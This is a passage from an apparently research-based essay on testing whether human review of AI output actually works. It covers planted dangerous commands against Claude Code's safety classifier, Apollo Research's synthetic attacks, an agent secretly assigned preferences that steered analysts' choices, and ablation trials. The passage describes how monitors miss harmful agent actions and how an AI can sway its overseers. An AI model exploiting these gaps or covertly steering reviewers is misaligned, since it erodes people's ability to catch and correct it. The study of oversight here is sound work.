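| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With the classifier alone, 116 of 1,053 dangerous commands get through. If a person must also approve each command, 110 get through. The person therefore stops 6 more commands, which raises the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The interval for this gain runs from about 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Without a classifier, the same people with the same skill would have added 13.6 points.

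The gain is small partly because the classifier leaves little to catch, and partly because testers tend to miss the same commands it does. Testers stopped 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. At their average rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16, and a shortfall that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Perhaps some of these commands looked less dangerous to anyone. Multiplying the two miss rates, as if the layers were independent, would make the combination look safer than it is.

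The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if a classifier screened commands first. They might do worse because dangerous commands would be even rarer once the classifier had removed most of them, or better if they saw far fewer prompts.

The calculation also leaves out false alarms, because Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the classifier in this experiment. Even a very low rate could outweigh the gain. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and people wrongly reject one safe command in 1,000. Among a million commands, adding human approval to the classifier would stop about 6 more dangerous ones and block up to about 1,000 safe ones. This could still be worthwhile, since deleting a company's database is much worse than a needless interruption, but people would also have to answer an enormous number of prompts.

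Which layer makes the final decision matters more. In the experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If a person's approval could overrule the classifier, the two together might stop little more than the person alone. Claude Code partly allows this, because it returns to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A user who knows about the earlier blocks may check more carefully than the testers did. Planting a dangerous command at that point could test this.

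Planted errors can also test the automated layer. The safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the classifier. Apollo then retested it on attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it had not, and the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. Holding back some planted errors is just as useful with human reviewers, who may otherwise learn what the planted errors look like.

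### When nobody knows the true errors

Some reviews are hard to test by planting errors, for example because the data set is finished and the question is how many mistakes are still in it. Two people can then review the same items without seeing each other's work. If their chances of finding an error are independent:

estimated number of errors = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 errors in a set of test questions, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 of those errors are on both lists. B found half of the errors that A found, so B's catch rate is probably about 50%. The 15 errors B found should then be about half of the total, which makes the total about 30. Together they found 25, which leaves about 5 that both missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations from animals they catch, mark and release.

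Someone has to confirm that the flagged questions really contain errors before doing this calculation. If A and B each also flag 5 sound questions, with no overlap, the formula gives 25 × 20 ÷ 10 = 50 errors instead of 30. The estimate is also too high if the reviewers specialise, say one in arithmetic and the other in wording, because they rarely find the same mistakes.

Shared blind spots instead make the estimate too low, and they are probably the more common problem. If the test contains 20 more errors that only a chemist would notice, and neither A nor B is a chemist, their counts stay at 20, 15 and 10. The estimate stays at 30, although there are now 50 errors. More generally, if some errors are hard for everyone, the two reviewers will mostly find the same easy ones, and the large overlap will make them look thorough.

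The Claude Code experiment can be used to check the formula because the true number of dangerous commands is known. Treating the testers as one reviewer and the classifier as the other gives 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978 dangerous commands, when there were 1,053. The total is only 7% too low, but the formula puts the number that both missed at 35, when it was actually 110. Two reviewers with the same training might well miss more of the same errors than a person and a piece of software would, so for them the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

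## Randomising the recommendation to see whether reviewers judge for themselves

Planted errors require a known right answer, but reviewers also decide questions that have none, such as which of two sound statistical methods to use. An organisation can test whether reviewers judge these questions for themselves by randomising which option the AI recommends across comparable cases, then measuring how much more often reviewers choose an option when the AI recommends it.

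### How the test works

Suppose reviewers must decide which of 200 borderline examples to keep in a training set. The AI recommends keeping a random half and dropping the rest.

| AI's recommendation | Reviewers keep | Reviewers drop |
|---|---|---|
| Keep (100 examples) | 78 | 22 |
| Drop (100 examples) | 34 | 66 |

effect of the recommendation = 78% − 34% = 44 percentage points

Because a coin flip determined each recommendation, the two halves differ only by chance, so a gap this large must come from the recommendation. If no reviewer does the opposite of what the AI recommends out of contrariness, reviewers would keep 34% of the examples and drop 22% whatever the AI recommended, and the recommendation determines the decision on the other 44%.

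If the effect were 100 points, the reviewers would add nothing to these decisions, because the AI alone would have made the same ones, while an effect of zero would mean that the AI's choice of recommendation made no difference. No value in between is ideal, since it is reasonable to give some weight to a well-informed adviser. Where there are right answers, reviewers should follow correct recommendations and reject wrong ones, so the test should score their responses to correct and wrong recommendations separately.

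Ordinary logs cannot replace the coin, since they do not distinguish agreement with the AI from deference to it.

### Fifty analysts and an agent with an assigned preference

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), tested the usual assumption that when experts work with an AI agent, the agent writes the code and the expert makes the decisions that matter (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for farms, and had to recommend whether to extend the service to all farms or end it.

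On the way they faced four choices in which both options were defensible. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

| Decision | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Comparison method | Adjusting for differences in levels | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time |
| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
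| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the service | Extend it |

For each analyst and each of the five decisions, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, never to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its view.

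On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's randomly assigned option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Recommending an option made them 72 percentage points more likely to choose it. The two figures are consistent, because if the recommendation decided 72% of the choices, the analysts would have matched it by chance on half of the other 28%, and 72 + 14 = 86. An agent working alone would presumably have taken its assigned option nearly every time, so putting an expert in charge changed about one choice in seven.

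Analysts gave up little by deferring on many of these decisions. On 77% of them, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Someone with no preference between two defensible options may as well accept the one the agent recommends. The analysts who had already taken a side are more informative. When the agent disagreed with them, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

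The coin flip for the final recommendation had a weaker effect of 17 points (p = 0.069), which corresponds to an interval from just below zero to about 35 points, so the true effect could be nil or substantial. One likely reason for the weaker effect is that the analysts had a standard to apply by then. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, explains that the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and each analyst had an estimate to compare with it.

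But that estimate depended on the four earlier choices. The agent's assigned preferences on those choices alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, so the exact figure should carry less weight than the 86%. Still, a test that randomised only the last step would have missed most of the agent's influence.

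The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis that suits the results, and registering late gives less protection. The delay is a concern mainly for the borderline result on the recommendation, because no reasonable choice of method would remove the 72-point effect.

The analysts may still have done better with the agent than they would have alone. IT之家 reports that in a comparison group who chose to work without it, 55% of analyses had serious flaws in the method or the code, against 6% of those done with the agent. The comparison group also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. People who chose to work without the agent may have been less skilled or less motivated, but it would be surprising if the agent had nothing to do with so large a gap. An employer could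 therefore sensibly want its analysts to use the agent, but could still be wrong to treat their approval as a second opinion.

The trial probably overstates how hard an ordinary agent pushes analysts towards one option. Its agent was told to take a side and rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. The data were synthetic, there was only one task, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had two years' experience or less. Experience did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 was too small to detect any but large differences between groups.

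Ordinary agents also have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, KIberblick reports. Ten teams using the same agent could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

### Heart sounds and an AI that stops working

Because both options were defensible and the agent was honest, the analysts' trial cannot show whether experts would have stopped bad advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings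 to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

In the first block, the doctors were right 81% of the time, but the AI alone would have been right 90% of the time, so their review lowered accuracy by about 9 points. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and the same doctors were right 58% of the time, so their review raised accuracy by 58 points.

The doctors would have prevented more errors by ignoring the AI. A random half of them had to give their own classification before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of those first answers stayed about the same throughout. From the second block on, they were more accurate than the answers doctors gave with the AI's help. A hospital with an AI this inaccurate would do better to switch it off than to have doctors check it.

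In the last block, doctors who wrote down a view before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had expected writing down a view first to protect doctors from bad advice. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so any doctor who first disagreed with it and then switched to its answer went from right to wrong.

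The trial suggests that forming a view first has no large benefit, at least for doctors who believe the AI is excellent, but it is too weak to show that doing so is harmful. The groups did equally well over all four blocks. Each group had only 24 doctors, whose scores varied widely, and an interval for the 12.5-point gap runs from about −2 to 27 points.

This may be because the doctors became less confident in their first answers as the AI got worse, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that doctors who had heard of the AI's 96% accuracy doubted themselves when its answers contradicted theirs.

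The last block was artificial. The researchers paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, so the study can't separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of the AI's wrong answers. The AI's accuracy also fell in the same order for everyone, so fatigue could have contributed to the result. A real malfunction might develop more slowly or affect only some patients, which would probably make it harder to notice.

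### The same mark from a colleague or a computer

Another version of the test keeps the recommendation fixed and randomises who appears to have made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half that an AI had. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2, so the mark was always wrong. They also saw a list of which of the pupil's five answers were correct, so anyone could work out the fair mark.

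When the work deserved 8, teachers ended up 1.4 points away from the fair mark if the 5 was labelled as coming from a colleague and 1.6 points away if it was labelled as coming from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the work deserved 2, the label made no clear difference. Teachers were therefore somewhat more willing to let an unfairly low mark stand if they thought an AI had given it.

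The label on the suggested mark had less effect than the mark itself. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague's work also left much of a 3-point error uncorrected, even though they had the right answer in front of them. Some may have been giving credit for effort or following their own habits. The experiment can't rule this out, because every group saw a suggested mark and so we don't know what teachers would have given without one. Even so, a deployer that worries only about deference to machines may overlook a more general reluctance to change an existing mark.

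Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers seeing a strict AI as competent. This explanation is the weakest part of the paper. The teachers rated the grader's competence after they had given their marks, so they may have rated it partly to justify those marks. On average, they also rated even the strict AI as less able than a colleague.

Randomising the label cannot show whether reviewers judge for themselves, because the label would also have no effect on reviewers who approved everything. The method is useful for narrower questions, such as whether reviewers will check less carefully after an organisation replaces human drafts with AI drafts.

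### What written explanations do

The agent in the analysts' trial gave arguments as well as recommendations, and the trial cannot separate their effects. Researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington studied explanations directly, with people screening innovation proposals. APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* summarises the result. The AI persuaded reviewers to reject ideas independent experts considered promising and to accept ideas the experts considered poor. Reviewers deferred to wrong advice more often when the AI explained itself, and they did better when it gave no reasons. The summary gives no effect sizes, and "wrong" means that the experts disagreed with the AI, which is a less certain standard than a heart recording with a known diagnosis.

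The result fits other research on how people respond to fluent explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a study in which users found a written account more convincing than a technical one in at least 90% of cases. They also understood the model better, but this did not affect whether they agreed with it. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) cites another study in which plausible explanations led users to trust an AI even when its predictions were wrong.

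Explanations can also help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. With the model's explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy follows from these figures:

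0.60 × 89.2% + 0.40 × 47.5% = 72.5%

This was 12.5 points better than the model alone. People who saw only the model's answer scored 48.5%, 11.5 points worse than the model alone. The explanations therefore made review helpful rather than harmful, although people still missed more than half of the model's errors.

The difference between the tasks may account for the conflicting results. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument for an answer, so a bad argument can expose a bad answer. Nobody can check whether an invention will succeed that way, so a reviewer has little to go on except how convincing the explanation sounds. If so, explanations should help when reviewers can verify them and do harm otherwise. An organisation can test this by showing the explanation for a random selection of its own cases and comparing how often reviewers accept right and wrong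 recommendations with and without it. If the explanation raises acceptance of both equally, it has only made the AI more persuasive.

### What reviewers' own accounts are worth

Reviewers' own accounts are poor evidence of whether they judged for themselves, though they are easier to collect than the results of these tests. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but when they had to justify them, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of them suspected that the agent's preferences had been fixed in advance, and those who had followed it every time were as confident as everyone else.

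Leaving the agent out may have been honest and even correct. A justification for a statistical method should be about the method, and a good argument is good whoever thought of it first. But if the coin had landed the other way, most of these analysts would have chosen the other option and probably defended it just as well. A good justification therefore does not show that the reviewer reached the decision independently. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

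The problem is older than AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The prices influenced both groups equally. The students admitted this, but most of the estate agents insisted they had relied on the property, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

Reviewers also can't be relied on to report that an AI has got worse. After the heart-sound trial, only 6 of the 48 doctors mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, though by the end it was wrong every time. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed. Even that figure may overstate how many did, because there was no comparison group with a steady AI to show how many doctors would say yes regardless. A hospital that waits for its doctors to complain could keep using a broken system for a long time.

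### Running a small version at work

The safest version of the test uses only cases where the organisation would accept either decision. Someone other than the reviewers picks these cases in advance. The AI drafts the best honest argument for each option, and the reviewer sees one of the two drafts, chosen by coin flip. Every statement in the drafts is true, and a reviewer who simply follows the recommendation still reaches an acceptable decision.

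Adding a third group of cases with no recommendation shows how much each recommendation shifts reviewers' decisions. Suppose reviewers in the training-data example keep 60% of the borderline examples when the AI recommends nothing. A "keep" recommendation then raises that share by 18 percentage points and a "drop" recommendation lowers it by 26, so reviewers defer more when the AI recommends dropping an example.

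Even when both options are defensible, the choice between them can matter a great deal to the person affected. A coin flip should not influence whether a real applicant gets a benefit, even if the rules would allow a refusal. For such decisions, and for any test with deliberately wrong recommendations, the organisation can use closed cases in a separate queue where the reviewers' decisions don't take effect.

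As with planted errors, reviewers should know that a test is under way but not which items belong to it. Because they know about the test, the result may understate how much they normally defer. Afterwards they should learn what the test was and be able to revisit their decisions. In the heart-sound trial, an ethics board approved the study beforehand, the doctors consented, and the researchers debriefed them all. A workplace also has to keep individual results out of performance reviews, since a few dozen decisions are too few to judge one person reliably.

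The number of decisions needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. If k and m are the shares who choose an option when the AI recommends it and when it recommends the other, and each group has n decisions, a 95% interval for the effect is:

(k − m) ± 1.96 × √((k(1 − k) + m(1 − m)) ÷ n)

In the example with 100 decisions in each group, the interval around the 44-point effect runs from about 32 to 56. With 25 in each group, it would run from 19 to 69, which rules out complete deference but little else. Each reviewer should get recommendations of both kinds, so that differences between reviewers aren't mistaken for an effect of the AI. If the work involves several choices in a row, the recommendation for each needs to be randomised separately.

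Reviewers who defer to the AI's recommendation on close calls may still stop a clear mistake, such as a dangerous command or a wrong dose. A large effect on close calls therefore does not prove that they would approve such mistakes, and only planted errors can test whether they would.

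## Switching the review off at random

The most direct way to measure what a review step contributes is to skip it for a random subset of items and compare their outcomes with those of the reviewed items. Unlike planted errors and randomised recommendations, which show how reviewers behave, this ablation of the review step measures how much outcomes depend on the reviewers.

### Skipping the review for random items

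Suppose developers submit 20,000 code changes written with AI, and reviewers can block any change they think is faulty. Software picks a random half to go through without review. Of these 10,000 changes, 100 cause a fault within a month. Reviewers see the other 10,000 and block 300. Of the 9,700 they let through, 60 cause a fault.

marginal contribution per item = 1.0% − 0.6% = 0.4 percentage points

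The review therefore prevents about 40 faults per 10,000 changes. Because the two halves differ only by chance, the reviewed half must also have started with about 100 faulty changes. Reviewers stopped about 40 of them, so the other 260 or so changes they blocked were sound. That makes the catch rate 40% and the false-alarm rate 2.6%.

The software should randomly choose whether a change gets reviewed only after the developer has submitted it, because developers who knew in advance that nobody would check a change might take more care over it. For training data, the experiment compares whole models, one trained on checked examples and one on unchecked examples.

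Skipping review on random items doesn't measure how much more careful developers are because they expect review. The same developers write both the reviewed and unreviewed items and expect a review each time, so they take equal care over both.

Other designs include deterrence, or cost less, or add less risk. The table runs from the most costly and risky to the least.

| Design | What it estimates | Main cost or risk |
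|---|---|---|
| Withdraw review team by team | The whole effect, including deterrence | Entire teams go without review for months |
| Skip review for random items | The faults reviewers stop and the sound items they block | Some items go unreviewed |
| Enforce reviewers' changes at random | The value of overrides | Some faults take effect after a reviewer has objected |
| Review afterwards, in shadow | What reviewers would have stopped | Reviewers' time |
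| Compare items on either side of a risk score | The effect of review on items near that score | A great deal of data |
| Compare strict and lenient reviewers | The effect of extra rejections on close calls | A great deal of data and strong assumptions |

### Withdrawing review team by team

Deterrence can be a large part of what a check achieves. *Monitoring Corruption*, a field experiment by Olken, covered more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, each of which normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. In about half of the villages, the people building the road were told that an audit was certain. Judged against engineers' estimates of what each road should have cost, missing spending was 19.2% in these villages and 27.7% elsewhere, according to the research centre J-PAL. An experiment that cancelled audits for random roads without telling anyone would have missed this effect,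 because every builder would have expected the same chance of an audit.

To measure deterrence, an organisation has to withdraw review from whole teams and tell them so. It can do this in a stepped-wedge trial, in which teams lose review one after another in random order. At any time some teams have review and others do not, so a change that affects everyone, such as a better AI model, does not distort the comparison.

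*Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty* (Haines, Botti and colleagues, 2021) describes such a trial for alarms that sound when hospital patients get out of bed. It covers 18 wards in pairs. In each pair, one ward stops using the alarms entirely and the other keeps a few. A company could likewise compare full review, no review, and review of only the riskiest items. Including the last option would help answer managers who say that a lighter review would have worked better than none.

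People may take months to react to the loss of a review. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, study a related problem, which is how people change as they keep receiving an AI's recommendations. Their method carries over to the withdrawal of a review:

total effect = immediate effect + effect of getting used to working without review

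Just after review is withdrawn, teams still work as they did before, so the immediate effect consists mostly of faults that reviewers would have caught. Most of the deterrence effect appears later. To separate the two effects, some teams must keep review throughout, some must work without it from the start, and others must lose it at different dates. Wang and Baiocchi would also have some teams return to review partway through, to show whether a period without it changes how a team works afterwards. Their design needs at least two teams for every time period, so a trial with five periods needs at least ten.

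Switching the review back on also guards against mistaking disruption for an effect of the review. In *Impact of disinvestment from weekend allied health services* (2017), Haines, Bowles and colleagues removed weekend physiotherapy and similar services from 12 hospital wards in Melbourne, and later introduced a redesigned version. Patients stayed an estimated 1.3 days longer after the service ended, and also an estimated 1.6 days longer after the new version began. The new service may have been worse than none, but staff may also have needed time to adapt to each change, or the analysis may not have fully removed a trend towards longer stays. If the trial had stopped after the first half, the longer stays would have looked like a good reason to keep the original service, with no sign that disruption or a trend might explain them.

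### Enforcing the reviewer's changes at random

An organisation can also have people review everything, then choose at random whether each block or change they make takes effect or the AI's original goes ahead. The online retailer Zalando randomly blocked its managers' changes to prices set by an algorithm, as Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) describe in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*.

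Only the overridden items matter in this comparison. An approved item goes ahead unchanged, as it would have without a review, so including it only adds noise. In the code example, reviewers blocked 300 of 10,000 changes, and about 40 of those were faulty. If half of the 300 are let through at random, about 13.3% of those let through will cause a fault, compared with none of those that stay blocked.

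effect per item = share overridden × effect per overridden item = 3% × 13.3% = 0.4 percentage points

This method gives the same answer as skipping the review but needs far fewer items. About 54 blocked changes in each group are enough to detect the difference, and reviewers would block that many while checking 3,600 changes. The test would let through about 7 faults. Skipping the review takes 7,800 changes in each group and lets through about 31 extra faults.

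The estimate covers the value of overrides, including the harm reviewers do when they make a sound item worse. It leaves out deterrence and anything else reviewers contribute, such as advice that helps a developer write better code later.

### Designs that leave the review in place

In a shadow review, items go ahead without waiting for a reviewer. Reviewers later look at a random sample without knowing how the items turned out, and record what they would have done. This adds no risk if the pipeline already runs without review. Because every item took effect, the organisation can count how many harmful ones the reviewers would have stopped and how many sound ones they would have blocked. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) similarly recommends reviewing a random fraction of cases in full when a system sends only part of each case to a person.

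A shadow review cannot show whether anyone would have acted on the reviewers' objections, or whether their corrections would have worked. Reviewers may also take less care when their decisions have no effect.

Another method compares items on either side of the risk-score threshold that many organisations use to decide which items a person must check. Items just above the threshold are nearly the same as items just below it, so a jump in outcomes at that point is probably due to the review. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020) used this method in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* to study software that flags Wikipedia edits for human moderators. The method fails if people can move their items across the threshold, so analysts look for an unusual cluster of items next to it, as in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022). The result applies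 only to items near the threshold, and review may be much more useful for the riskiest ones.

Comparing everything above the threshold with everything below it would not isolate the effect of review. Meta, for example, lets some low-risk code changes go live after automated checks alone. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers undo these changes a third as often as other changes, and that these changes cause production incidents a fiftieth as often. Meta chose them because they were low-risk, so they would probably have done better than the rest with or without human review. The figures suggest that the system is safe, but they don't measure what reviewers would have added.

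Differences between reviewers can also serve as an experiment if the pipeline assigns items to them at random. Suppose a strict reviewer rejects 10% of items and a lenient one rejects 2%, and that 0.5% of the items assigned to the strict reviewer lead to faults, compared with 0.9% of those assigned to the lenient one.

faults prevented per extra rejection = (0.9% − 0.5%) ÷ (10% − 2%) = 5%

The extra strictness prevents one fault for every 20 additional rejections. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains the method using the example of patent examiners. The method assumes that reviewers affect outcomes only by accepting or rejecting, which would be false if the strict reviewer also gave better advice. In its simplest form, it also assumes that the strict reviewer rejects everything the lenient one would. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen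 and Leslie, 2025) describes how to partly test such assumptions.

The 5% figure applies only to borderline cases, which one reviewer would reject and the other would accept. An organisation can use it to decide how strict its reviewers should be, but not to predict what would happen without any review, because both reviewers may reject the most obvious faults.

### How many items the test needs

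Faults are rare in most pipelines, so skipping the review at random takes a large number of items. Let q₀ be the share of items that cause a fault without the review, q₁ the share with it, and m the average of the two. The number of items needed in each group, by the formula in *Statistical primer*, is:

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.842 × √(q₀(1 − q₀) + q₁(1 − q₁))]² ÷ (q₀ − q₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless review will appear to have an effect in one test out of 20. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, the chance of detecting an effect of this size if it exists.

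| Faults without review | Faults with review | Items per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 0.6% | about 7,800 |
| 1.0% | 0.8% | about 35,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | about 78,000 |

Halving the effect makes the test more than four times as large. If faults are ten times rarer and reviewers catch the same proportion, the test must be ten times as large. In the first and last rows, the two groups together have about 125 faults. A company can therefore roughly estimate how long a test will take from how long its pipeline takes to produce 125 faults.

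The groups do not have to be the same size. If the company skips the review for only one change in ten, it needs about 4,000 unreviewed and 36,000 reviewed changes to detect the difference in the first row. This takes more changes overall than equal groups would, but only about half as many go unreviewed.

Some faults are too rare even for this. If one item in 100,000 is dangerous, no ordinary team will see enough of them. There are several ways to learn something anyway:

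- Plant errors to measure the catch rate, then multiply it by an estimate of how common real faults are. Reviewers who catch 60% of faults in such a pipeline stop about 6 per million items.
- Give every item a score for severity, so that near misses and minor faults count as well. The number of items per group is then about 15.7 × s² ÷ D², where s is the standard deviation of the scores and D is the difference in average score worth detecting. A scale that gives one disaster 10,000 points will make s enormous, and the test may need more items than before.
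- Pool results from several teams or companies. They should run the same kind of review, and the analysis should compare items within each team before combining the results.
- State an upper bound. If n items skip the review and none causes a fault, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 30,000 items without a fault, the review can hardly be preventing more than one fault per 10,000 items.

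The upper bound is often the most one can honestly report. Whether it justifies ending the review depends on how much damage a single fault could do.

### Selective labels and other sources of error

Ordinary records contain no outcome for a blocked item, which is known as the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives the example of a bank that finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. Likewise, nobody can prove from the records that blocking a code change was unnecessary.

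Similar changes that reviewers approved may be a poor guide to what a blocked change would have done, because the reviewer may have blocked it for a reason missing from the records, such as a conversation with the developer. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with decision-makers who have information that is not in the data. In that case, without further assumptions, the data yield only a range of possible answers.

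Skipping the review at random solves the problem of unseen outcomes, because everything in the skipped group takes effect. But sometimes a person decides in both groups, for instance when a company compares two kinds of review. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows that randomisation still helps. In the paper's trial, a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation on bail in a random selection of cases. Nobody can know whether a person who had to pay bail would have behaved well without it. But if the groups are the same size, both should contain about the same number of people who would have behaved well. If one group has 10 more people who went free without bail and behaved well, it should have about 10 fewer on whom the judge imposed bail needlessly. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference in needless bail between the groups,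 but not the total in each.

The judge made the decision in every case, so there was no group in which the algorithm decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still calculate upper and lower limits for the algorithm's performance on its own, because they had its recommendation for every case. This approach is useful wherever the law requires a human to make the decision.

Even a randomised test can give a wrong result if the people who reviewed the items also judge the outcomes. A reviewer who missed a fault the first time will probably miss it again, and one who made a change will tend to think it an improvement. The assessors should be different people who do not know which items skipped the review. They should also search both groups equally hard, or the reviewed group may appear to have more faults only because more people looked at it.

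Spillover occurs when the treatment of one item affects another. A faulty change that skipped review may break a sound one that passed it, which makes the comparison understate the value of review. At Zalando, the price of one product affects sales of similar products, so Huelden and colleagues randomised clusters of related products instead of single ones. Reviewers can also cause spillover. If half the items skip review, reviewers have twice as long for each of the others and may do better than usual. Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. They also prove that if outcomes steadily improve or worsen with each exposure, randomising item by item always gives a biased estimate of the overall effect.

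Reviewers who learn that a test is under way may become more careful, or may resent it and stop trying. Zalando's managers did not know about the experiment, so they could not change how they set prices because of it. If the test cannot be kept secret, running it for longer may help, because people are likely to return to their old habits.

Stopping early can also mislead a team. If it checks its results five times and stops as soon as they are significant at the 5% level, a review that has no effect has about a 14% chance of appearing to have one. Tests stopped this way also tend to exaggerate the effect, because they are more likely to stop when chance has inflated it. The team should fix the number of items in advance, or plan a few interim checks with a stricter threshold at each. A separate rule should end the test at once if it is causing serious harm.

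### When the test finds no difference

A test that finds no significant difference does not prove that the review is useless. In the trial of weekend hospital services, Haines and colleagues decided beforehand that they would accept removing the service only if they could rule out a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of patients who suffered harm such as a fall. The estimated rise was 1 point and not statistically significant, but the interval ran from a 1-point fall to a 3-point rise, so the trial had not shown that removing the service was safe.

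Before a test begins, the organisation should therefore state the smallest effect it cares about. This may follow from the costs. If a review costs $2 per change and a fault costs $500 to repair, the review pays for itself only if it prevents at least 0.4 faults per 100 changes. The company can then read the interval for the effect as follows:

- If the whole interval lies below 0.4 points, the review is not worth its cost.
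- If the whole interval lies above 0.4 points, the review is worth keeping.
- If the interval includes 0.4 points, the company still does not know, even if the result is statistically significant.

The code example falls under the last point. With 100 faults in 10,000 unreviewed changes and 60 in 10,000 reviewed ones, the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.15 to 0.65 percentage points. The review clearly prevents some faults, but it may or may not be worth $2 per change.

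Showing that a review makes no important difference can take more items than showing that it works. Let δ be the smallest effect that matters, which the researchers must choose themselves, as *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* points out. If the review truly has no effect and a share q of items causes a fault either way, the number needed in each group is about:

n = 2q(1 − q) × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ δ²

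When 1% of items have faults, ruling out an effect of 0.4 percentage points takes about 9,700 items per group, and ruling out 0.2 points takes about 39,000. No test can prove that an effect is exactly zero, so in practice a review counts as a ritual if its effect is too small to matter.

A precise result near zero may mean that reviewers do nothing, or that they prevent some faults and cause as many others by changing sound items. In the second case, the company should try to keep the good overrides and stop the bad ones before it abolishes the review. The test also covers only the faults that occurred while it ran, so a month without a disaster is little evidence of whether reviewers would have stopped one.

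### When it is acceptable to withhold a review

The case for withholding a review is strongest when nobody knows whether it helps. Haines, Botti and colleagues cite a 2013 review of medical journals in which 40% of studies that tested an established practice found evidence against it. If human review has a similar record, many organisations are paying for checks that do nothing, and could use the reviewers' time for checks that work. *Decommissioning care* (Sheikh, 2017) treats trials that withhold a service as a way to measure what the service is worth, as well as a way to cut costs.

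Uncertainty alone does not justify skipping a review at random, however. An organisation should not do so if one unreviewed fault could kill someone or cause other serious, irreversible harm, unless another adequate check remains. For example, a hospital must not send out unchecked doses to see what happens. An organisation also should not skip a review at random if the law requires a person to decide, or if it has promised the people affected that a person will.

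Random enforcement also means that the organisation lets some items through after a reviewer has objected to them. If one of them causes harm, the organisation cannot say that it had no warning. One solution is to let reviewers mark an objection as serious before the coin flip, and to enforce all serious objections. The weekend-services trial had a comparable safeguard, which let staff still provide the service to patients who met criteria that local clinicians had set in advance.

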